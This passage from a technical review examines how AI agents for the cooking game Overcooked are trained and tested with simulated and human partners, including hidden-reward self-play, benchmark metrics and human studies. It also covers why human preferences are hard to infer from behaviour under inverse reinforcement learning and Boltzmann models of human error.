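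That shows the scripts aren't copies of training partners, but they may still be extreme versions of them. HSP can draw a hidden reward of +10 for each tomato in a pot and nothing for anything else, which describes the tomato-placer exactly. HSP has no weight for leaving things on counters, but a partner rewarded for taking onions has to put each one down before it can take the next, so it might scatter them anyway. The scripts therefore test HSP mostly on preferences that its designers had anticipated. The results are stronger evidence against the other methods, because a person who only wants to cook tomatoes is easy to imagine and very easy to help.

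### The study with people

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30, over 90 percent of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of the five kitchens. In the first stage, participants played with the four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked the agents by helpfulness. In the second stage, they tried to score as many points as possible in 24 games, three with each agent in each starting position. The agents waited seven timesteps before every move, because participants in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could add little to the score.

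The free-play stage is a good addition, since someone playing for points may give up a preference that the agent handles badly. The scores from the second stage, averaged over the two positions, were:

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Distant Tomato | Many Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 330.3 | 182.9 | 123.0 | 335.9 | 316.8 |
| MEP | 327.0 | 188.5 | 135.7 | 327.9 | 320.6 |
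| TrajDiv | 323.9 | 180.8 | 108.8 | 321.6 | 323.5 |
| HSP | 327.4 | 187.2 | 156.6 | 318.8 | 382.5 |

The agents scored similarly in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, HSP led by about one soup per game. Its agent passed onions across the middle counter more often than the others and was the only one that could pass them from both the top and the bottom of the kitchen.

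The largest gain is in Many Orders, where the HSP agent averaged 5.64 soups per game from the middle pot and no other agent averaged more than 2.03. Participants noticed that the other agents kept to the pot in front of them, even when the person tried to use the middle one. Those agents failed to cooperate, but the failure isn't obviously about preferences, because using all three pots is a better way to score points.

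The Distant Tomato kitchen tests preferences most directly. When people had started a tomato soup, the HSP agent added an average of 1.41 tomatoes per game to the pot, while the other agents never added any. It also spoiled fewer soups, making 0.21 wrong placements per game compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. The other agents' rates were also low, which suggests that people playing for points didn't often cook tomatoes.

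Yet HSP had the lowest average score in this kitchen. The difference is small compared with the variation between games, and when people preferred onions, HSP scored 340.3, close to fictitious co-play's 343.7. HSP may also have scored lower because its help let people carry on making tomato soup, while people whose tomato soup got ruined were likely to go back to onions, which earn points faster.

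Twelve people per kitchen is a small sample. Yu and colleagues call the gain in Counter Circuit significant but report no statistical test. Each person's six games with an agent are not independent, so it is cautious to count them as one observation, which leaves 12 observations per agent. On that basis, HSP's lead over the next-best agent is about 2.5 standard errors in Many Orders and 1.9 in Counter Circuit. Everyone played with all four agents, so comparing each person's scores across agents might give a clearer result. The evidence for Many Orders is fairly good, but Yu and colleagues designed that kitchen themselves, as they did Distant Tomato.

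### Building test partners from rewards

Clones require human recordings, and every game needs new scripts. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues instead use their behaviour-preferring agents, which pursue event rewards alongside the task reward. They multiply the task reward by 0.1 or 1 and give at most three other events a non-zero weight. They also reject any candidate that can't deliver a soup with its own best response. This produces up to 194 candidates per kitchen, from which they choose up to 30.

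Their determinant test for choosing partners is called best-response diversity. If θ_i holds the event counts of the best response to partner i, then

BR-Div = det(K), where K_ij = θ_i · θ_j.

If two partners both call for an agent that cooks once and never delivers, both have the vector (1, 0), and the determinant is 1 × 0 − 0 × 1 = 0. If the second partner instead calls for an agent that delivers once and never cooks, its vector is (0, 1) and the determinant is 1.

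The score is also different. Average points give the most weight to partners with whom any competent agent would score highly, so Wang and colleagues use best-response proximity:

BR-Prox = the interquartile mean of J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner).

An agent that scores 60 with a partner gets a ratio of 0.75 if the best response to that partner would score 80, but 0.3 if it would score 200. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of these ratios and averages the rest. This makes the result more stable, but it could also hide the failures that HSP is meant to prevent. If an agent ruined every soup with one partner in five and did well with the rest, all of its failures would fall in the lowest quarter and be left out of the average.

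To test whether scores with these simulated partners rank training methods in the same order as scores with people, Wang and colleagues collected usable data from 145 participants. Each participant played a game of about a minute with each of seven agents in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The researchers then ranked five of the training methods by score with people and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare that ranking with the one from each kind of simulated partner. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

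| Test partners | HSP's place, Coordination Ring | Correlation with people | HSP's place, Counter Circuit | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3rd | – | 1st | – |
| Event-reward partners | 2nd | 0.90 | 1st | 1.00 |
| Behaviour-cloned models | 2nd | 0.90 | 3rd | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4th | 0.70 | 4th | 0.10 |

In Coordination Ring, the event-reward partners and the clones produced the same ranking, which differs from people's only by swapping two adjacent methods. The case for the new partners over clones therefore rests on Counter Circuit. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, which left four methods to order, and a random guess would get that order right once in 24 tries. The new partners' result there is encouraging, but it comes from only one kitchen. Counter Circuit also supports what Yu and colleagues said about clones, because HSP ranked third with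 clones but first with people.

Across nine kitchens and three pool sizes, HSP came first in 13 of 27 rankings and MEP in eight. The methods barely differed in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. Relative to the best response, all the methods did worse with skilled test partners than with less skilled ones, possibly because their training pools contain too few kinds of expert.

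### Whether the test favours HSP

Wang and colleagues' warning about similar training and test partners also applies to their own benchmark. Their appendix describes HSP's training pool as analogous to their test partners, and this similarity could partly explain HSP's 13 first places.

If the overlap in rewards gave HSP a large advantage, HSP would rank higher with event-reward partners than with people. It ranks only one place higher in Coordination Ring, and it ranks first with both in Counter Circuit. The football results are also evidence against a large bias. The test partners there came from event rewards too, but HSP's proximity score was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for TrajDiv and 0.78 for both fictitious co-play and MEP, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The advantage from shared rewards therefore seems small where it can be checked. But the two kitchens with human results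 account for only six of the 27 rankings, so at least seven of HSP's first places have no human results for comparison.

The participants' scores avoid the problem, because the participants weren't generated from a reward function. As in the earlier results, HSP came out ahead in Counter Circuit but not in Coordination Ring. Wang and colleagues built their software on HSP's code, but they trained the agents again and tested them with many more people, so HSP's advantage in Counter Circuit now looks solid. The study doesn't test the tomato-lover, because neither kitchen lets people choose between ingredients.

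More recent comparisons don't fill this gap. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recorded games between partners with hidden event rewards and their best responses. The network uses its earlier games with a new partner to predict what that partner's best response would do next. It outperformed HSP and MEP with unfamiliar partners, and people preferred it as a collaborator. The test partners again had event rewards, but CooT had also trained on similar ones, so the overlap didn't favour HSP alone. CooT can also use several past games with the same partner, while HSP's agent is designed for a first meeting. The result suggests that hidden rewards are useful for generating training data even when the final agent learns in another way.

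CooT's kitchens did not include Distant Tomato or Many Orders. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested its agents with people in 2026 and compared them with self-play, fictitious co-play, MEP and several newer methods, but not with HSP.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is inadequate for comparing methods of zero-shot coordination, because most failures in it come from unfamiliar situations. Biased partners leave objects in odd places and use pots that other partners ignore, so an agent that trains with them encounters a wider range of situations. This broader experience, rather than anything about what people want, could explain the result in Many Orders.

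Varied starting positions might even explain part of the tomato result. An agent that often began practice games with two tomatoes already in a pot could learn to add a third, even if no partner in its pool preferred tomatoes. None of these experiments tests this by giving an ordinary pool equally varied starting positions and comparing the result with HSP. The evidence so far therefore supports training with HSP's partners more strongly than it supports the claim that modelling preferences makes them useful.

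### Points or participants' ratings

Yu and colleagues treat participants' opinions as a more fundamental measure than scores, because a person with a preference may knowingly choose a strategy that earns fewer points. The two measures differed in Distant Tomato, where participants commonly agreed that HSP was the best partner although it had the lowest average score.

After free play, participants preferred HSP to all the other agents in four of the five kitchens. In Coordination Ring they ranked MEP higher, even though their most common complaint was about agents blocking the way and HSP was the only agent that would move aside. The researchers compare two agents by taking the share of people who ranked the first one higher and subtracting the share who ranked it lower. With 12 people, an 8–4 split gives a difference of 33 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would happen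 by chance about 39 percent of the time if people had no preference. The split would have to be at least 10–2 for that probability to fall below 5 percent.

Wang and colleagues found that ratings and scores were generally consistent. But they had told participants to score as highly as possible and offered a bonus for reaching 160 points, so there was little reason to value an agent for anything else. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) also found that the two measures mostly agreed when people compared a self-play agent with one trained by a new method. The new agent won on both score and preference in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The study still treats performance as only one possible influence on how people feel about an AI teammate.

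Neither measure shows much about how the players did the work. In many kitchens one player can make soup alone, so a capable person can make up for a partner who does nothing useful, and a capable agent can score well while ignoring the person. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore count interdependent actions, in which one player's action makes the other's possible. For example, a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up. This pair of actions counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a served soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

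They paired leading Overcooked agents, including HSP's, with people and with learned human models, and consistently found few constructive pairs. The agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to start working together, and teams with higher scores did not necessarily cooperate more. In preliminary experiments, adding the measure to the training objective increased cooperation of this kind without reducing the score. But someone who would rather cook alone may be best served by an agent that stays out of the way, and that agent would get no credit under this measure.

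## What a hidden reward can represent, and what behaviour cannot reveal

HSP's list of events limits which preferences its simulated cooks can have. Yu and colleagues prove two results about hidden rewards without that limit and use them to justify describing people by rewards. Both results assume a non-adaptive human, whose actions depend only on the current state of the game, so they don't cover people who adjust to the agent as they play.

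### A reward for every policy

Lemma 5.1 concerns a single simulated human. For any policy π, there is a hidden reward R_w under which the game has a Nash equilibrium where the human plays π. A cook who fetches only tomatoes and a cook who walks in circles are therefore each playing an equilibrium policy under some hidden reward.

Under the plain expected return, the lemma can be proved by setting R_w to zero everywhere. The human then gets zero reward whatever she does, so she can't gain by deviating from π. If she is paired with the agent policy that scores the most points alongside π, the agent can't gain by changing its policy either. But a reward of zero fits every policy equally well, so training a partner on it could produce any behaviour.

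Yu and colleagues avoid this by adding an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Each player i now maximises

E[Σ_t γᵗ (R_t + α · H(π_i(·|s_t)))],

where R_t is that player's own reward at step t and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. With a reward of zero, the only best policy is now to choose every action equally often, so the trivial proof fails.

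The new proof starts from the human's policy and works back to a reward. Let π_a be the agent's best response to π under the task reward. Hold π_a fixed and treat the agent as part of the kitchen. If the human takes action a in state s, the next state is s' with probability

P'(s'|s, a) = Σ_ã P(s'|s, a, ã) · π_a(ã|s),

where ã runs over the actions the agent might take. Only one player now has decisions to make. Let Q(s, a) be the total she can expect if she takes action a and then continues with π. With the entropy bonus, π is optimal when its probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Taking logarithms gives

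Q(s, a) − Q(s, a') = α · [log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s)].

The action probabilities therefore fix the differences in value between actions. In the proof, subtracting the part of Q that comes from later states gives the reward for an action. Yu and colleagues allow any choice for the one number per state that remains free.

One choice gives a very simple reward, R_w(s, a) = α log π(a|s). For example, if a cook picks tomatoes 73 percent of the time and onions otherwise, and α is 1, her reward is log 0.73 = −0.31 for tomatoes and log 0.27 = −1.31 for onions. If she keeps to 73 percent, her average reward is −0.58 and her entropy bonus is 0.58, for a total of zero. Always picking tomatoes would give her −0.31 and no bonus, and an even split would give −0.81 + 0.69 = −0.12. Every other mix also totals less than zero, so picking tomatoes 73 percent of the time is her best policy.

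Since the cook's total is zero in every state, it makes no difference to her which state comes next, so she has no reason to plan ahead. π is therefore her best policy with any partner, not only with π_a. This reward is the policy rewritten as a table of numbers. It is high for whatever she usually does, whether from taste, from habit or because she misread the pot.

Yu and colleagues state the lemma for all policies, but the logarithms are finite only if every action has positive probability. A cook who never touches an onion would need a reward of minus infinity for touching one, while the same proof assumes that rewards are bounded. This is easy to repair by letting her take an onion one time in a million, which makes the reward for it −13.8 and leaves her behaviour practically the same.

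The entropy bonus itself is a bigger departure, because Yu and colleagues define HSP's equilibrium without one. Without the bonus, a player with a fixed partner never needs to randomise its actions to maximise its reward. A simulated cook with a slight preference for tomatoes should then fetch them every time, not 73 percent of the time.

### From one person to a population

Theorem 5.1 extends the lemma to P_H, the unknown distribution of human policies. For any tolerance ε, there is a distribution P_R over hidden rewards, with an equilibrium chosen for each reward, such that the best agent for the resulting simulated partners has an average score with the true human population within ε of the highest possible.

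The proof rounds each human policy to a grid on which all probabilities are multiples of 1/K. If |A| is the number of actions, rounding changes no probability by more than |A|/K. It changes the expected return by at most

2|A|R_max / (K(1 − γ)²),

where R_max is the largest reward possible in one step. By the lemma, each policy on the grid has a reward that produces it. The proof gives that reward the same probability in P_R as the share of people whose policies round to that grid policy. Training on P_R is then the same as training with the rounded population. The rounding error counts twice, because it can lower the trained agent's score and raise that of the ideal agent it is compared with. A grid with K ≥ 4|A|R_max / (ε(1 − γ)²) is fine enough.

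In Overcooked, with six actions, 20 points per soup and γ = 0.99, a tolerance of one soup requires K = 240,000. The rounding must also be done separately for every state of the game, so the proof can't be used as a practical procedure.

The main difficulty is that the proof constructs P_R from the human population itself. A researcher who knew what share of people's policies round to each grid policy would already know P_H almost exactly and could train the agent with it directly. The theorem shows that people can be described with rewards instead of policies without losing anything, but it does not show which rewards to draw or justify drawing every combination of weights equally often, as HSP does.

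Yu and colleagues argue for rewards on the practical grounds that a few features can describe what people want, so a distribution over rewards can be much simpler than one over policies. That may well be true of preferences about soup, but the rewards in the proof use as many numbers as the policy itself, one for every action in every state. HSP's event weights cover far fewer policies and cannot represent even the cook who prefers the far pot. The case for event rewards therefore has to rest on the experiments.

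### Working back from behaviour to goals

Yu and colleagues propose estimating likely rewards from human data. This would mean inferring what people want from what they do, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Any method needs a model of how goals lead to actions. If the model allows for mistakes, very different goals can fit the same behaviour.

Suppose a cook picks tomatoes over onions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more she values tomatoes than onions, and β is her precision, or how strongly her values govern her choices.

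| Value gap Δ | Precision β | Chance of picking tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

Only the product of the two numbers affects her choices. In the first two rows she prefers tomatoes, but by different amounts. In the last row she prefers onions and tends to pick whichever ingredient she values less. Watching her cook more soups wouldn't show which row is right, because all three predict 73 percent however long she plays.

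Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more natural example than someone who tends to choose what she likes less. Alice is playing poker and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and his confidence may have convinced her that he has them. The two goals are exact opposites, but either can explain her call because each is paired with a different belief about Bob's hand.

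Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so even unlimited data on the person's behaviour would not identify the reward.

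Being unable to identify a person's reward from their behaviour would be a serious problem for an agent that tried to act on that reward. The agent's regret is the difference between the value it could have achieved under the reward and the value it does achieve. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Behaviour alone can't rule out that this reward is the person's.

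Inverse reinforcement learning has always had a milder version of this problem, because even a perfectly rational person may act the same way under two different rewards. An observer can often tell those rewards apart by watching the person in other environments, where the rewards would lead to different actions. This may not work when the observer also has to guess how rational the person is.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

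A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and it is tempting to rule it out by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then give three explanations that fit any policy π:

- The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
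- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these degenerate explanations takes only a program for π and a few more lines. Even a sensible explanation can't be much simpler, since running its planner on its reward must also produce π.

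The proof of Lemma 5.1 uses a construction very close to the planner that seeks the highest immediate reward. As with that planner, the reward α log π(a|s) is higher for actions the person usually takes, and she does not need to look ahead. The lemma therefore shows that hidden rewards can represent any behaviour, but it does so with a reward that nobody would accept as a description of what a person wants.

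We can't use simplicity to determine the direction of a preference either. Any explanation (p, R), with planner p and reward R, can be turned into (−p, −R), where the new planner treats every reward as its negative. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program, but it describes a competent tomato-lover as someone who hates tomatoes and always acts against that preference.

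Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a sensible explanation of a real person would be much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which choices are mistakes, which people disagree about. The conjecture may be false in a small kitchen, because "wants soup, takes the shortest route, slips one time in ten" is a short program. But the sensible explanation would then be shorter than the degenerate ones by a few lines at most, and such a small difference could depend on the programming language.

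Other measures of simplicity don't work much better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

Yet people constantly judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. For example, someone who watches a cook deliver ten soups assumes that she isn't trying to avoid delivering them.

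### Learning a person's biases with a little help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions can achieve. They used a neural network as the planner so that it could learn a person's biases from examples, and assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome under −R also fits the person's behaviour on every task. They therefore also assumed either that they already knew what the person wants on some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to the person.

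The simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal and five had a bias, such as planning only a short way ahead or being too sure that a move would succeed. Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each. To score a method, they planned optimally for the reward it had inferred and measured how much of the true reward the resulting plan earned.

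| What the method assumes | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Biases learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

A little help can therefore turn a worthless reward into a useful one. Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic, because a neural network plans only approximately. An exact planner that did not try to learn biases earned 98.1 percent with the optimal demonstrator. It also beat both successful learning methods with all six noise-free demonstrators, including the five with biases. They concluded that the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases.

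That conclusion is too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators. With the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned only 8.7 percent. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9 percent, well below both learning methods. Real people are surely noisy, so the learning methods may suit them better. But no real people took part, and people may not have the same biases from one task to another.

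If an observer knows someone's bias, the bias can even help reveal that person's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with a grid containing a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

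### How wrong the error model can be

Any realistic model of human error will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in the model are harmless under each of two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

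Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks better actions more often according to a particular exponential formula. If the person follows some other rule, the observer still recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person gives every action some probability and gives the best action the most. For the cook who picks tomatoes 73 percent of the time, the exact formula doesn't matter if tomatoes are her better choice. To recover the full ordering, the observer can be wrong only about the person's precision. An observer who assumes that people are always optimal can't be wrong at all, whether the aim is to recover the optimal policies or the full ordering.

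Requiring the best action to be the most common is a normative assumption. It excludes the cook with a precision of −1, and it also fails for some ordinary people. If a cook carries her onions past the nearest pot out of habit, her usual action isn't her best one, and the observer will conclude that she likes the far pot. Random slips mislead the observer less, provided she usually takes the best action.

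Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also proved that a small error about how actions lead to new states, or about how heavily the person discounts the future, can lead the observer to infer a very different reward from the true one. In 2022 they had expected the inferred reward to be only slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards put all policies in the same order, to 1. However small the error, the distance between the true reward and the inferred one can be at least 0.5, which they regard as very large. An observer who makes no error can still go wrong by using the inferred reward in a slightly different environment, because two rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 in the new one.

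Suppose a cook puts an onion on the counter, and her partner takes it at once half of the time. She might be indifferent to what happens to the onion, or she might gain 100 if her partner takes it at once and lose 100 otherwise. The expected reward for passing an onion is zero in both cases, so both rewards predict the same behaviour. If her partner instead takes the onion at once 60 percent of the time, the expected reward is still zero for the indifferent cook, but under the second reward it is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, which gives her a reason to pass more onions. With larger gains and losses, an even smaller change in the partner would have the same effect.

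In a shared kitchen, then, a new partner is effectively a new environment. The proof of Lemma 5.1 uses the same fact when it makes the agent part of the transition probabilities. A reward inferred from people playing with one another may therefore poorly predict how they would play with an agent.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that such failures may disappear if the observer considers only a limited set of rewards. HSP's event weights are a limited set, and it seems unlikely that many people feel as strongly about a single onion as the cook in the example. This restriction prevents HSP from representing every cook, but it could make it easier to infer what a cook wants if her true reward is in the set.

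Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can lead to a reward that is as wrong as possible. This is less serious than it appears, because their proof uses rewards close to zero. With a precision of 1, a cook who values tomatoes 0.01 more than onions picks them 50.25 percent of the time, and a cook with the opposite preference picks them 49.75 percent of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two, but these cooks hardly care which soup they make. The confusion would matter much only if the cook cared a great deal and acted almost at random, since a difference in value of 1 with a precision of 0.01 also gives 50.25 percent.

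### When the ambiguity matters

HSP avoids most of these difficulties because its agent never has to work out what its partners want. It trains in the kitchen where it will later work, and it only needs training partners that act as people might. If one of them keeps using the far pot, the agent can learn to bring a dish there without knowing why. Ni and colleagues' system, described earlier, doesn't have to work out what its partner wants either, because it chooses a specialist by predicting what the partner will do next.

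Shah and colleagues provide direct evidence that a method can predict behaviour well without inferring the right goal. They moved the walls on their maps and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves. The version that learned biases without help, whose inferred rewards had been useless, was the most accurate for all six noise-free demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of the moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Its planner and reward were both wrong, but their errors cancelled when it used them together, and the reward was useless only when a competent planner acted on it.

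This supports Yu and colleagues' idea of estimating rewards from human data. A researcher could infer rewards by assuming the recorded players were fully competent, then train simulated players to pursue those rewards competently. The inferred rewards would represent the players' habits as preferences, which would misdescribe their psychology but wouldn't harm the training. However, Carroll and colleagues' players were recorded playing with other people, whereas HSP would train the simulated players with an artificial partner. The same rewards could produce different behaviour with a different partner.

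An agent predicting someone in a new kitchen can't rely on errors cancelling in this way. Suppose a cook has always walked past the nearest pot to use a far one, and in the new kitchen the far pot is twice as far away. If she prefers the far pot, she may still make the trip. If she wrongly believed that the old near pot was full, she will probably use the near one here. Recordings from the old kitchen fit both explanations, so the agent needs some other reason to favour one of them, or practice with partners of both kinds.

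An agent meant to give the cook what she wants would need more than practice with both kinds of partner. It should bring tomatoes if she picks them 73 percent of the time because she likes them, but onions if she prefers onions and has a precision of −1. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases. HSP's agent doesn't have to tell them apart, because its goal is to score points in the game.

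## Random errors and persistent errors

Hidden rewards describe an unusual cook as someone who wants unusual things. The more common approach assumes that she wants what the game rewards and sometimes fails to do the best thing. The standard model of this kind is Boltzmann rationality. If Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s, she takes that action with probability

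P(a|s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β · Q(s, a')).

The sum runs over all her possible actions, and β is her precision.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route A is worth 4, route B is worth 5 and route C is worth 1. With a precision of 1, the exponentials of these values are 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, so the commuter takes B with probability 148.4 / 205.7, or 72 percent. She takes A 27 percent of the time and C only 1 percent, because the formula makes a mistake rarer the more value it loses. At a precision of zero, the values have no effect and she takes each route with a probability of one third. As precision grows, the probability that she takes B approaches 1, and at a precision of 5 it is already 99 percent.

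The formula has two origins. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, each option has a positive desirability v, and a person chooses it with probability v divided by the sum of v over all options. Making v an exponential function of reward gives the Boltzmann formula.

The other origin is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Suppose an observer knows only how much reward a person earns on average. Many distributions over her behaviour fit that average, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy because any other would add a further assumption. Maximising −Σ p log p while holding the average reward Σ pR fixed gives −log p + βR = constant, so p is proportional to exp(βR), where β is the multiplier that makes the distribution's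 average reward match the known average.

In this second version, the person chooses a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that this is equivalent to following one fixed random policy, so once the observer knows the current state, the person's past actions don't help predict her later ones.

### A cook who always walks clockwise

Suppose a cook can carry dishes around a central counter by either of two equally long routes. If each route has value V, the chance that she goes clockwise is exp(βV) / (exp(βV) + exp(βV)), which is 50 percent whatever her precision β. An observer using this model who watches her go clockwise ten times in a row still predicts 50 percent for the next trip.

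Now suppose instead that each person has a fixed tendency p to go clockwise, and that before watching her the observer considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Ten clockwise trips have probability p¹⁰, so by Bayes' rule the observer's belief about p becomes proportional to p¹⁰. The chance that the next trip is clockwise is then

∫p¹¹ dp / ∫p¹⁰ dp = (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12,

or about 92 percent. The observer needed no data on other people and didn't favour clockwise in advance. Ten clockwise trips in a row would happen once in 1,024 tries under the first model and once in 11 under the second, so they are strong evidence for a fixed tendency.

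Adjusting the precision doesn't help. If clockwise is slightly slower and the cook keeps choosing it, the best-fitting non-negative precision is zero. The model would then predict that all her choices are random, including her movements between the onions and the pot.

During training, a simulated partner with Boltzmann errors chooses its direction independently on every trip. In a game with ten trips, it would go the same way every time in only one game out of 512. The agent therefore gets almost no practice with a cook who always goes the same way, although she is easy to work with once the agent knows her habit and walks in the same direction.

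E3T's results with people suggest that random errors are still useful in training. A partner's random errors take the agent into situations it would otherwise never see, which may be enough preparation for kitchens where people's habits rarely cause problems.

### Choosing a whole policy

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to policies. Their Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) gives each policy π the probability

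p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The person in effect draws a policy once and then keeps to it. After she has taken actions a₁ to a_t in states s₁ to s_t, Bayes' rule gives

p(π | her actions) ∝ p(π) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_t|s_t),

and the prediction for her next action is the average of π's probabilities under this updated distribution.

Suppose the commuter takes route A on four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, with a probability of 72 percent, but the BPD now predicts A with 73 percent. The BPD figure assumes that β is 1, J is the reward per trip, and every mix of the three routes is equally likely before rewards are considered. Under the same assumptions, the BPD would have predicted B on the first day, but with only about 46 percent. The same precision therefore means something different in the two models, because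 the BPD gives substantial weight to people who regularly take a worse route on some of their trips.

Treating every mix of actions as equally likely is a choice, because the exponential only reweights policies and needs a starting distribution to reweight. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α for the action probabilities in each state. At α = 1 all mixes are equally likely, while a smaller α gives more weight to people who nearly always do the same thing in the same state.

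For the clockwise cook, every tendency gives the same return, so the exponential has no effect and only α matters. If she has made n trips, all clockwise, the predicted chance that the next trip is also clockwise is (n + α) / (n + 2α).

| Clockwise trips seen | Boltzmann rationality | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 92% | 98% |

The BPD still assumes that the person wants the task reward and usually acts close to optimally to get it. It would treat a cook who loves tomatoes as making a persistent error that loses a lot of reward, and so would give her a low prior probability. It also assumes that people don't adapt to their partners.

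### Building the distribution with neural networks

A policy sets the probabilities of six actions in every state of the kitchen, so there are too many policies to list and weigh. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a network that takes two inputs, the current state and a vector z of 1,000 random numbers. Each z gives a different policy, so holding z fixed for a whole game produces one simulated person with consistent habits. In a small test where a picker carries apples round an obstacle, they used a z with only two numbers. After training, one number controlled the picker's route to the tree, and the other controlled the route back.

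Training has to bring the network's distribution of policies, q, close to the BPD. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it is the same as maximising

E[β · J(π)] − KL(q, starting distribution).

The first term rewards good policies, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can increase it. Without the second term, every z would lead to the same best policy.

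That second term is too hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and Dragan estimate it with another network, the discriminator. The discriminator is given ten states and actions from a policy and learns to classify whether the policy came from q or from the starting distribution. When it is fully trained, its score d(π) equals log(q(π) / starting probability of π), whose average over q is the KL divergence. The policy network therefore learns to maximise E[β · J(π) − d(π)], which rewards it for cooking well and penalises it for producing policies that are easy to distinguish from random ones.

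To predict a person's actions, the researchers draw 50,000 policies, play one game with each, and train a transformer on the results. The transformer learns to predict the next action from the current state and all the player's actions so far. It never computes the updated distribution over policies, but it has to learn roughly the same thing to predict well. A version that explicitly estimated a person's z was slower and less accurate.

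None of this uses recordings of people, but the researchers have to know the reward and choose β and α. They set β to 10, the lowest precision they found that did not bring the simulated players' scores close to zero.

### Predicting people in the kitchen

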